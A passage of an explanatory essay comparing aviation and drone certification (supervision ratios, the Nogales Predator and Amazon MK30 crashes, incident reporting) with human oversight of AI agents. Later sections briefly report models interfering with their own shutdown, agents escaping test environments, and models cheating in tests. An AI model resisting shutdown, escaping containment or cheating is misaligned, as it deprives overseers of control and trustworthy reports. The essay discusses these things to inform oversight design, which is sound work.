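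When no automatic action is safe, the agent has to hand the task to a person. The King Air flight suggests two requirements for this handover. First, the person should be able to take over part of the task, such as phoning the supplier, without cancelling the rest. Second, the handover message has to describe the actual situation. Autoland sent controllers a preset message that the pilots were incapacitated when they were not. Ordinary software should therefore compile an agent's handover message from the bank's or pharmacy's records, listing what the agent has completed, what is pending and when the next step is due.

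Developers can test all this in a copy of the payment system. They can stop the agent after every step, cut its connection, feed it an outdated balance or remove one of its permissions. Ten steps and five kinds of failure make only 50 combinations, so they could repeat each one hundreds of times and have a separate program check the ledger afterwards. They should also send some handovers to a person who doesn't answer, because an agent that fails at night may have nobody to take over until the office opens.

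## Studies of remote supervision: how much one person can watch

A handover also fails if the person who should take over is already busy. Critics raised this concern about the Wingcopter 198, whose maker wanted one remote pilot to supervise up to 20 drones. One individual, ALPA and an association of crop-spraying pilots questioned that ratio, according to the final criteria in the Federal Register. ALPA argued that even with heavy automation, the pilot must keep track of each drone's path, its systems, other traffic and obstacles. It wanted more studies before the FAA wrote any criteria. The Small UAV Coalition asked for criteria that would allow more than 20 drones per pilot.

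The FAA let the applicant choose how many drones one pilot would supervise. Wingcopter must run both the durability tests and the failure tests at the highest ratio it wants approved, and the drone fails if that ratio leads to a loss of control or containment. The rule is sensible, but the tests measure only what happens to the drones, so the drone would still pass if the pilot lost track of half the fleet during an uneventful test.

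### Two calls at once

ALPA also said the chance of a pilot having to intervene with several drones at once must be "extremely remote", and doubted this was feasible given satellite-navigation interference and unexpected gusts. The FAA answered that the required reliability would depend on the concept of operations, and gave no number.

A rough calculation shows why ALPA was worried. Suppose one pilot supervises 20 drones, and each needs three minutes of the pilot's attention once every ten hours on average, at random times. While the pilot deals with one drone, the other 19 need attention an average of 19 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.095 times, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − e^(−0.095), or about 9 percent. Together the 20 drones need attention twice an hour on average, so one will need it while the pilot is busy with another about once every five and a half hours.

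| Drones per pilot | Share of the pilot's time spent on calls | Average time between overlapping calls | Longest wait if all call at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 100 hours | 12 minutes |
| 10 | 5% | 23 hours | 27 minutes |
| 20 | 10% | 5.5 hours | 57 minutes |
| 50 | 25% | 55 minutes | 2 hours 27 minutes |

A pilot supervising 20 drones is idle 90 percent of the time, but on most eight-hour shifts at least two drones will need help at once. Doubling the number of drones makes these overlaps about four times as frequent. If "extremely remote" means one in 10 million hours, the customary figure for large aeroplanes, overlaps would meet that standard only if each of the 20 drones needed help no more than about once in 14,000 hours.

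If two pilots share 40 drones, the ratio is still 20 drones per pilot, but a pilot is much more likely to be free when a drone needs help. With the same rate of calls, both pilots would be busy only about 2 percent of the time. Sharing requires that drones can be transferred between control stations, and the Wingcopter criteria require a test of such transfers only if the applicant asks for approval of that feature. The second pilot would also need time to work out what was happening.

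All of this assumes that the drones call independently. If a jammer blocks satellite navigation across the delivery area, all 20 may call at once. A pilot who gives each one three minutes reaches the last after 57 minutes, by which time a drone cruising at 70 knots could have flown 66 nautical miles, so only an automatic fallback can handle such a failure. The criteria don't specify how many drones the failure tests must affect at once. A test that cuts off satellite navigation to one drone while the other 19 fly normally would be much easier to pass than one that cuts it off to all 20.

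### The power to end or redirect a flight

Under rule D&R.310, the applicant must show by test that the pilot can safely discontinue a flight and can re-route the drone in flight. The FAA treats these as separate capabilities because discontinuing brings the drone straight down, while re-routing lets it avoid a hazard and continue.

Honeywell, which makes aircraft electronics, asked the FAA to let either the pilot or "an augmenting system" do both jobs. It argued that detect-and-avoid equipment, onboard software and a ground system could work together to do them. The FAA refused because the pilot in command is directly responsible for the drone and so must be able to give any command needed for safety.

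That is an argument about responsibility. The FAA offered no evidence that a pilot would do either job better than Honeywell's system, and with 20 drones in trouble the pilot would clearly do worse. But the refusal does little harm, because D&R.310 lets an applicant add an automatic system as long as the pilot can still intervene. The pilot can then deal with cases that the software's designers overlooked, provided the link works and the pilot is paying attention.

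### Experiments with several vehicles

Researchers were studying remote supervision long before delivery drones, mostly for the military. In 2005, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Dervon Chang had 36 licensed pilots fly simulated missions with one drone and with two. The pilots had to follow a route, search for targets and watch for system faults. An autopilot and spoken alerts each improved their overall performance. The autopilot also improved the pilots' target search, even though it did not do any searching, because it left them more attention for the task.

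Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested larger numbers in 2007. They asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect simulated missiles in flight to new targets while handling other tasks. The missiles flew themselves, so the operators only made high-level decisions. Each operator supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance declines sharply once a person is busy more than about 70 percent of the time.

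That threshold would be a bad way to set the number of drones per pilot. It would allow 140 of the drones in the table, since each takes up half a percent of the pilot's time. A limit on average workload prevents exhaustion, but it doesn't ensure that the pilot is free when a drone is heading for a helicopter. The missile result doesn't establish a safe number for deliveries either, because that number depends on how often the vehicles need help and how long they can safely wait for it.

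### Taking over after a quiet spell

Too little work causes different mistakes. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a plain dial for two hours and report the occasional jump of twice the usual distance. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half hour.

Reliable automation can make people worse at noticing its failures. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published two experiments with 40 people on a simplified flight task. When participants had to steer and manage fuel as well as watch an automatic monitoring system, they became much worse at noticing its failures after about 20 minutes if its reliability was constant. They did better if its reliability varied. When watching the system was their only task, they caught failures efficiently in both cases. A supervisor with other work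 may therefore be most likely to miss a failure in the machine that has seemed most dependable.

Cummings and colleagues ran a longer experiment in 2013, in which 30 people supervised a group of simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The system needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and participants were distracted for almost half the time. Still, the second-best performer was distracted for nearly a third of the session but checked back often enough to help when needed, an approach that suits problems that can wait a few minutes.

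In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long drivers take to resume control of an automated car. They put 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 miles per hour and asked them to take over in situations that weren't emergencies, sometimes while they were reading. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. A drone flying at 70 knots covers more than 900 metres in 26 seconds. If a design counts on a person to respond, the slowest responses matter most, and an average would not show them.

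These experiments lasted minutes or hours, so a remote pilot on the hundredth uneventful shift may be less attentive than the volunteers. ALPA asked the FAA to require control stations designed to reduce the effects of long periods of low workload. The FAA instead took the control station out of the type design. Applicants must specify what the station needs to do, including how it alerts the pilot, but the final criteria contain no requirement about boredom.

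### Airliners with one pilot in the cruise

EASA has studied a smaller change, in which an airliner has only one pilot at the controls for part or all of the flight. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs), one pilot would fly the cruise alone, and in single-pilot operations (SiPOs), one pilot would handle the whole flight. *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assessed the risks for the agency.

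The report concluded that with current cockpits, a level of safety equivalent to two pilots "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists pilot incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking among the unresolved risks. Its headline overstates the finding, which applies only to current cockpits. EASA had already postponed its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025).

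IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, cites the study to argue that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot. The study doesn't prove that, and IFALPA's members have jobs at stake. But certification rules require the applicant to show that a change is safe, so failing to demonstrate equivalence is enough to stop it.

In the cruise arrangement, the fallback is a fully trained pilot resting a few metres away, and EASA still couldn't show that one person at the controls was enough. A remote pilot supervising 20 drones is a much weaker fallback, acceptable only because the drones carry nobody and can land or come down by themselves.

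### How the Citation exemption failed

In 1984, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began allowing some pilots to fly certain Cessna Citation business jets alone, although the type certificate required two pilots. It withdrew this permission in September 2026. The change affects roughly 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption For Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026).

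FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) gives three main reasons, the first of which is that the training had broken down. Companies that held exemptions trained and tested pilots, then endorsed them to fly alone. A review that began in 2024 found incomplete records, training in the wrong kind of device, and improper checks, some with falsified records. Thirteen of the 14 exemption holders in one class of training provider lost their exemption or were refused an extension. In May 2025, a Citation flown by one pilot crashed, killing the six people on board and injuring eight on the ground. The FAA found that the pilot had received an improper check six months earlier, though investigators have not yet determined the cause of the crash.

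The second reason is the accident record. Over 18 years, the exempted jets flown by one pilot had about twice the accident rate of other Citations certified for one pilot. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the second pilot, because both groups had only one. Differences in the aircraft, their age or their pilots' training could explain some of the gap. The FAA also calculated the rate per aircraft rather than per flight hour, so a group that flew more would look worse.

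In October, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford gave a more relevant comparison, which differs from the one in the notice. He said the accident record for single-pilot flights under the exemption was more than twice that for two-pilot operations, according to AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026). *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that industry groups had already asked the FAA to release its data. The groups also object that the withdrawal punishes pilots who followed the rules as well as those who didn't, and they have proposed allowing single-pilot flights with extra training and an approved modification to the aircraft. Bedford agreed to continue the discussions.

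The third reason, and the most useful for other kinds of supervision, is that the training companies held the exemptions but had no continuing involvement with the pilots who relied on them. If a company lost its exemption, its former students might not know and could keep flying alone. The FAA contrasts this with exemptions for airlines, which remain responsible for their pilots. A regulator that accepts a trained person as a safeguard needs somebody to keep checking that the person still has the training.

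### Supervisors without a pilot's licence

According to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, the Part 108 proposal for routine drone flights out of sight would assign that responsibility to the operating company. The company's operations supervisor would have to make sure staff are properly trained. The flight coordinators who watch the drones would not need a pilot's licence, but the FAA expects Wingcopter's tests to use pilots certified under the rules for crewed aircraft.

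A flight coordinator would give high-level commands through an automated system instead of steering like a conventional remote pilot, as DLA Piper (2025) explains. Drone companies objected that this would effectively rule out direct control by a pilot. The restriction has advantages in an emergency, because someone who rarely flies by hand is likely to do it badly, and a command such as "land at the nearest safe site" takes less skill and time. But if the software can't carry out the command, the coordinator needs another way to stop the flight.

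The proposal also weakens the argument the FAA used against Honeywell. The agency insisted that a pilot be able to re-route because the pilot was directly responsible. Under Part 108, the company would be responsible, so the FAA would need a safety reason for any powers it required a coordinator to keep.

### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The EU AI Act already describes a similar role for people overseeing AI. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, resist trusting its output too readily, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence,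 training, authority and support.

In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI built into regulated products, they moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. An agent that renews prescriptions could fall under the product rules if it counts as a medical device. An agent that pays a company's suppliers would probably not be high-risk, however much money it controls.

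Article 14 lists sensible abilities for overseers but sets no limit on how many systems one person may oversee, no response time and no test of whether overseers catch mistakes. The only firm number it sets is for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A company could give an employee a stop button and a training course, assign that employee 200 agents, and plausibly claim to have provided each ability. Compliance would then depend on what "effectively" means. The Wingcopter rule suggests a good way to decide this, which is to test the oversight at the highest ratio of agents to overseers the company intends to use.

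### How people oversee agents now

The best public data come from programmers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, found that new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5 percent for new users. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it.

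Anthropic interprets the data to mean that experienced users stop approving every action and instead watch for moments when they need to step in. This is plausible and resembles the change from flying a drone to supervising one. But users may interrupt only because they thought of a better idea, and the data don't show how many harmful actions nobody interrupted. The agents in use have also become much more capable since then, which gives users more reason to look away.

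Asking for approval at every step doesn't guarantee attention either. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission requests. That rate would be appropriate if nearly all the requests were harmless, but users who clicked without reading would also produce it.

The workload makes careless approval likely. Suppose an accountant oversees 20 payment agents, each of which asks for approval every ten minutes, and a proper check takes one minute. Checking every request properly would take 120 minutes of work each hour. The company must hire another accountant, send fewer payments for review or accept 30-second checks with no breaks. The agents may also share a fault. If an update makes all 20 misread the same kind of invoice, the errors will arrive together, as the drones' calls did when satellite navigation failed.

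### Microsoft's rule on shutdown

A person who notices an error also needs the agent to obey. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called it a constitution of sorts, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide models from 2027. Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, human control ranks above capability, autonomy and finishing the job.

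This is the right order of priorities for a supervised agent, particularly since some models interfered with their own shutdown in Palisade Research's tests. The draft shows what Microsoft wants, but the company had not yet used it in training, so there are no results to show whether its models comply. D&R.310 requires more, because the applicant must demonstrate that the pilot can end a flight. A regulator could similarly require a developer to interrupt an agent thousands of times, including just before it finishes a task, and report every time it carried on. Even if an agent always stopped when told to, stopping it would be unsafe at some moments, as the half-finished bank transfer showed.

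### When the supervisor is only someone to blame

In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The operator behind the wheel had been looking at a phone. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The software was not designed to alert the operator when emergency braking was needed. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

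The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the person takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. The Tempe operator had a brake pedal and a duty to watch the road, so there was some basis for the blame. But Uber relied on the operator to pay unbroken attention for hours, and the monitoring experiments gave it good reason not to expect that.

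A named supervisor counts as a fallback only if the company can show that the person usually notices problems and stops them before they do harm. For a payment agent, the company can measure this by planting false invoices among the real ones. Airport security similarly tests screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. If the supervising accountant stops all of 300 planted invoices, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 percent on the share she misses. That bound applies only to frauds like those planted and to the number of agents she was overseeing.

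The planted invoices should arrive at unpredictable times, including late in the day and when many other requests are coming in. They also have to continue after approval, because people look harder for things they expect to find. An accountant who sees a planted fraud every afternoon will probably be more alert than one who hasn't seen a fraud in a year. If her catch rate falls when the company gives her ten more agents, the approval should limit her to the earlier number. If the money leaves before she can respond, her catch rate is zero, and the company should not list her as a safeguard.

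## Service records and accidents after approval

After approval, a fleet can quickly fly more hours than it did in all its tests. Amazon's MK30 delivery drone flew 1,070 hours on about 6,300 flights before it began deliveries, an average of ten minutes a flight. Amazon reports that the FAA monitored the final outdoor phase of testing. *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026) gives the company's figure for November 2026 as nearly 6,000 flights a day. At ten minutes each, those flights total about 1,000 hours a day, almost as many as the whole test campaign. A fault that occurs on average once in 10,000 hours had only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in the tests, but at this rate would appear about every ten days.

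### What the delivery companies have counted

The drone delivery companies Zipline and Wing had together completed more than 2 million deliveries worldwide by November 2025, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The figure presumably comes from the companies, and it can't be used to calculate an accident rate because it doesn't include flight hours, crashes or injuries. At that point, Amazon hadn't published a delivery count since passing 100 in 2023. In late 2026 it reported delivering hundreds of thousands of packages that year, but it didn't give flight hours or accident figures either.

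Amazon's accident rate can be estimated very roughly. Gil lists two MK30 crashes in 2026, in Richardson, Texas, and Huntington Woods, Michigan. If "hundreds of thousands" means between 200,000 and 900,000 ten-minute flights, the drone crashed about once every 17,000 to 75,000 flight hours. The true rate may be higher because this counts only crashes that reached the news, and two crashes are too few for a precise estimate. SORA's target would allow about one crash every 65,000 hours for a drone up to three metres across flying over a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre. Amazon's crash rate could be above or below that target.

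No injuries have been reported from the MK30 accidents described below, but that does not show that the drone meets SORA's target of one death per million flight hours. At its current pace, Amazon's fleet would need almost three years to fly a million hours.

NTSB investigations don't cover every drone collision. When an MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, in November 2025, the NTSB classed the collision as a "non-action event" and did not investigate, so a count of its investigations would omit it. According to FAA's *Drone Normalization* (2026), seven drone operators hold air carrier certificates, few enough that the agency could reasonably publish hours and accidents for each.

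### Nogales: a fallback that needed the engine

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona, while patrolling the border for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). The drone had a 66-foot wingspan and could weigh up to 10,000 pounds. Nobody on the ground was hurt. The crash was the first uncrewed-aircraft accident investigated by the NTSB (2007).

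A pilot employed by the manufacturer, General Atomics, was flying the aircraft from a ground station with two almost identical consoles. The pilot normally used the first console, while a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the second. Each console had a lever whose middle position cut off the engine's fuel when the console controlled the aircraft, but locked the camera's iris when it controlled the camera. The agent usually left the lever in the middle position.

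The investigators' account, reproduced in Aviation Accident Summaries' *Aviation Accident Summary CHI06MA121*, gives this sequence:

1. Before take-off, the first console could not connect to the aircraft. Spare parts were scarce, so a technician swapped the main processor cards between the consoles, and the link then worked.
2. Soon after 3 a.m., the first console froze. The pilot decided to move to the second, and the agent left the room.
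3. The checklist required a second crew member to help and the pilot to match the levers before switching. The pilot, who later said he was in a hurry, skipped both steps. As soon as the second console took control, its lever shut off the fuel.
4. Without the engine, the aircraft ran on its battery and switched off equipment to save power, including its satellite link and transponder.
5. The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why, and thought the second console had frozen too.
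6. To start the lost-link procedure, the technician switched off the ground transmitter. The procedure called for a climb to 15,000 feet and a preset route until the crew could reconnect.
7. The aircraft followed the route but could not climb. It glided down behind the mountains, out of reach of the ground station's radio.

The pilot's instructor came in shortly after the technician switched off the transmitter and saw that the levers were in the wrong positions. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), the second console had been working, and the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised the problem. But the console's main display was not showing engine data, and every fault triggered the same tone. The crew lost their best chance of a restart when they cut the link. The automatic ignition couldn't restart the engine because it needed the satellite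 system, which was already off.

Even with a working engine, the aircraft could not have landed without a link. Under the lost-link procedure, it would have circled until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along the route. CBP had no standard method for keeping lost-link routes away from people, and it had changed some of them without telling air traffic controllers.

A failure analysis should have caught the main fault, which was that an engine stoppage also disabled the transponder, the satellite link and the automatic restart. CBP had not required General Atomics to do a full analysis. A test that stopped the engine and then cut the link would also have revealed the problem.

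The service record also contained warnings. The consoles had locked up nine times in three months, twice on the day of the flight, and the operators had treated this as routine and restarted them. In 2004, the Coast Guard had lost engine power on a very similar aircraft after the same kind of switch, but that crew restarted the engine.

The approval did not depend on any of this evidence, so none of it stopped the flight. At the time, the FAA allowed such flights under one-year certificates that defined the airspace and sometimes set other limits. FlightGlobal reports that it issued 110 of them in 2006. CBP could not certify that its aircraft was airworthy, and the FAA temporarily waived the requirement to do so, citing national security and experience with similar aircraft.

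The human safeguard was also weak. The pilot had 27 hours on the Predator B and had not completed the training module on transferring control in flight. CBP had verbally approved him to fly only with his instructor in the room, but the instructor was in another building. The NTSB named the skipped checklist and the absent instructor as the probable cause, and the lockups, maintenance and CBP's oversight as contributing factors. That puts too much weight on the pilot, because the lever's usual position on the backup console would stop the engine. A better remedy, proposed after the accident, was to make the ground station block a transfer unless the lever positions matched.

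### The MK30: motors off in mid-air

Amazon's drones fly under an exemption and an air carrier certificate, according to the FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision*. Remote pilots oversee the flights, but the drones take off, navigate and land by themselves.

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 drones crashed within four minutes of each other at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The first was about to land when it cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet, and the second did the same at 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, explains that faulty readings from the lidar, a laser sensor that measures height, made the software register a landing. Falling from those heights takes less than four seconds, so a remote pilot could not have helped.

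The NTSB's finding for one of the crashes, copied in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, was "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update". Bloomberg reported that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain, but FLYING points out that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The cause of the sensor error is therefore uncertain, but in both accounts a wrong altitude reading after a software change led to the crashes.

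Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath that pressed in when it touched the ground. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the software confirmed a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. Amazon removed the prongs from the MK30. It called it irresponsible to assume that one system would have prevented an accident with another, and said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors.

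If the source described the vote correctly, two working prongs would have outvoted the false lidar reading. In the older design, mud could jam both prongs and make them outvote a correct lidar reading. But a common cause would have had to affect both switches, whereas on the MK30 a bad altitude reading was apparently enough.

Failure analysis should have caught this before the drones flew. Cutting the motors in flight is among the worst things the software can do, and one false reading should never be able to cause it. Amazon's analysis is not public, so it's unclear whether the company missed this failure or wrongly counted on another safeguard. An update after the FAA's approval in October 2024 introduced the error, so earlier flights could not have revealed it. It appeared in testing after the update, at a range with no customers below.

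Amazon kept delivering until 17 January 2025, then paused. It cited dust in Arizona, which could also disturb the altitude readings, and told Chain Store Age that the crashes were not the primary reason. The tests should have covered desert dust if the planned operations included Phoenix, but Amazon discovered the problem only after it began flying there.

The FAA approved the fixes on 12 March. FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action* reports more than 5,000 test flights. Even if none failed, that many flights could not rule out three failures a day at Amazon's present volume, so the case for the fixes has to rest mainly on knowing how the sensors fail.

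Another MK30 crashed in February 2025 while Amazon was testing the drone's emergency landing. Staff had put a cart in the delivery area and flown another drone overhead. The MK30 descended to avoid the other drone, struck the cart and came to rest, then rose again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed. NTSB's *Amazon MK30, N265PA, accident occurred on February 21, 2025* (2025) lists "Aircraft control - Pilot" among the findings, although its account describes only what the drone did. The test was useful because it combined two hazards that a drone might handle well separately.

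### Cranes, trees and cables

The next accidents involved obstacles. Amazon's ground crews in Tolleson, Arizona, checked for new obstacles from rooftops twice a day. They found none at 06:58 on 1 October 2025. Between 07:30 and 08:00, construction workers raised a crane on the delivery route. At 09:49, an MK30 flying at its planned height of about 200 feet hit the crane's boom, according to the investigators' narrative in NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025).

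According to NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), a second MK30 struck the same crane at about 09:58. The first had reached the crane in less than two minutes. If the second took the same route, it departed about seven minutes after the first one's data stopped. A rule that held all departures after an unexplained loss of data would have kept the second drone on the ground.

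The risk assessment should have caught this hazard. Two scans a day cannot protect a route from a crane that workers can raise in half an hour. The MK30's sensors are also supposed to trigger an emergency landing when it meets an obstacle, and it isn't clear why they didn't prevent either collision. Amazon stopped Arizona flights on the Thursday and planned to resume them on the Friday after an internal review (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*).

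A larger cargo drone, Pyka's Pelican Cargo, crashed for a similar reason. Its planners had missed a tree about 15 feet taller than those around it, and the aircraft had no sensor to detect the mistake, according to the accident record republished by NTSB Reports (2026). Both drones depended on a person's description of the surroundings, and tests flown with a correct map won't reveal what happens when the map is wrong.

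The Waco drone hit a cable while climbing away from a customer's backyard, then made an emergency landing. Amazon itself reported the event. A year later, on 20 November 2026, another MK30 struck a fibre-optic cable while leaving a delivery in Huntington Woods, Michigan. A resident told local television that it lost a propeller. The 83-pound drone hit a garage and became tangled in power lines. The FAA is investigating. Amazon may have changed the drone after Waco, but the Michigan crash suggests that thin cables near houses are still a problem as the company expands to nearly 500 cities and towns.

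### Duties that continue after approval

Aviation authorities call the work of keeping an approved design safe "continuing airworthiness". For type-certified aircraft, it includes several legal duties:

- Reporting: in the United States, a type certificate holder must report certain failures within 24 hours of establishing that they occurred. EU rules generally allow 72 hours.
- Correction: if a defect is likely to affect other aircraft of the same design, the authority can issue an airworthiness directive. Nobody may then fly an affected aircraft without complying.
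- Maintenance: the manufacturer must supply instructions for inspections, repairs and replacing parts. The FAA's drone criteria require these too.
- Grounding: the authority can stop the whole fleet. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX from March 2019 to November 2020, and let it return only with new software and other changes.

For a drone under an exemption, the FAA can use the conditions of the exemption and the operator's approval to similar effect. But it was Amazon that decided to pause after the dust problem and the crane collisions. Although the company had the best information, it also had a reason to keep delivering, so a regulator should set some stopping conditions in advance.

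The other duties depend on recorders. Telemetry from the Predator B showed where the fuel lever had been. Nobody had recorded the conversations in the ground station or the phone calls after the aircraft disappeared, and the NTSB recommended that CBP start recording both.

The Nogales investigators also asked for a minimum equipment list, which specifies the parts that may be broken when an aircraft flies. On the accident flight, the second console's satellite control was already out of order. A payment agent needs a similar list. For example, if the database of known frauds is offline, the agent should probably stop paying new suppliers but could keep paying the monthly rent.

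### When a change needs new approval

US rules divide changes to a certified aircraft design into minor and major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability, handling or anything else that affects airworthiness. Manufacturers can often make minor changes under a procedure already agreed with the FAA. All other changes are major, and the manufacturer must submit evidence before the FAA approves them. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to re-examine almost the whole aircraft, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate.

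Exemptions can also require approval for changes. In a petition summarised by the FAA, UPS's drone airline cites a numbered change request that Matternet submitted for its M2 drone in 2021.

The size of a software change is a poor predictor of its effect on safety. Changing a few lines can make the motors stop in mid-air, while a complete redesign of the customer's delivery screen may not affect safety. Engineers therefore trace which functions the change could affect and repeat the tests for those. This is easier when the original evidence is organised by function, as in a failure analysis. Flight hours apply to the whole aircraft, so it's harder to say which of them a change has invalidated.

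EASA has pointed out that relying on many hours of testing makes later changes costly. Suppose a manufacturer has flown 3,000 hours to support an approval and wants to update its software every three months. If each update required the full test, ten drones flying eight hours a day would need about 38 days to complete it. To avoid this, the manufacturer might delay a useful safety fix or describe a major change as minor. Repeating only part of the test takes less time, but the regulator then needs good reasons to believe that the rest of the aircraft still behaves as before.

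### Which AI incidents reach a regulator

By late 2026, a few laws required AI developers to report serious incidents.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
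| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Deaths or injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, catastrophes, and some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents involving a risk of critical harm | 72 hours, from January 2027 |

The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, but that duty will have little effect until the main rules for those systems apply, mostly from December 2027.

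These duties appear to have produced no public statistics so far. California's first annual summary, which will omit companies' names, is due in 2027. It isn't clear whether Anthropic or OpenAI filed a formal report after their agents escaped from test environments.

The thresholds are also much higher than in aviation. California's law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, so it would not apply if a payment agent lost $50,000 to a false invoice. None of the three laws would cover an attempted payment to the wrong account that a checking program blocked. Yet a blocked payment, like the cable strike in Waco, is a minor event that can reveal a fault before it does serious harm. Regulators of agents would learn most from these minor events because they are much more common.

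News reports are a poor substitute for official investigations. The OECD's AI incident monitor is based on press coverage. Its AI-generated entry, *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), attributes the December 2024 crashes to an AI malfunction in which the drones mistook rain for the ground. The NTSB's final report recorded no rain, so a developer who relied on the entry might test for rain and miss the actual fault.

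### Whether a record carries over to the next model

An aircraft design can remain in service for decades, but an AI model may be replaced within weeks. The two leading models in Epoch AI's October 2026 tests had successors by mid-November. A company that makes 1,000 payments a day and changes models every two months would have a record of only about 60,000 payments for each version.

For safety purposes, replacing a model is closer to a new design than to a minor change. An aircraft engineer can usually show that a new sensor leaves the wings unchanged, but retraining a model can alter all of its parameters at once, and nobody can confirm by inspecting them that it still handles invoices the same way. The new version may be better on average and still fail at something the old one did reliably.

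If a developer's last five models all performed in service as their tests had predicted, a regulator still has some reason to trust the tests of the sixth. The developer's name alone is much weaker evidence. For example, two Google models had very different cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests. They belong to different product lines, though, so the comparison doesn't show how much a single update changes a model.

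When a system is updated, evidence about the parts that stay the same carries over best. The service record of a program that enforces a spending limit still applies after the model behind it changes, provided the new model has no new way around the program. Past incidents also remain useful as tests. Every false invoice that fooled an earlier version should go into the test set for all later versions, along with variations that the developer has not used in training.

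A company can also run the new model on past payments without letting it move any money. If the old and new versions disagree on 400 of 60,000 payments, an accountant who spends five minutes on each disagreement can check them all in about 33 hours. This is a good way to find new errors, but it misses frauds that both versions failed to detect. It also works less well for long tasks, because if the new version would phone a supplier where the old one sent an email, the records don't show what the supplier would have said.

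The company needs to know when the model changes. If the company rents the model over the internet, the supplier could update the model under the same name or withdraw the approved version. An approval should therefore name an exact version and require notice of any change, including changes to the agent's instructions and tools.

Updates can also correct a whole fleet quickly. Waymo's December 2025 recall of 3,067 driverless cars was a software update, according to the NTSB. But an update can spread a new fault just as fast. If 10,000 companies use an agent, its developer could give the new version to 100 of them first and keep the old version ready to restore. That would limit the damage from a fault that appeared within days, but not from one that appeared only when the companies prepared their year-end accounts.

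## Approvals outside aviation: diagnosis, prescriptions and driverless cars

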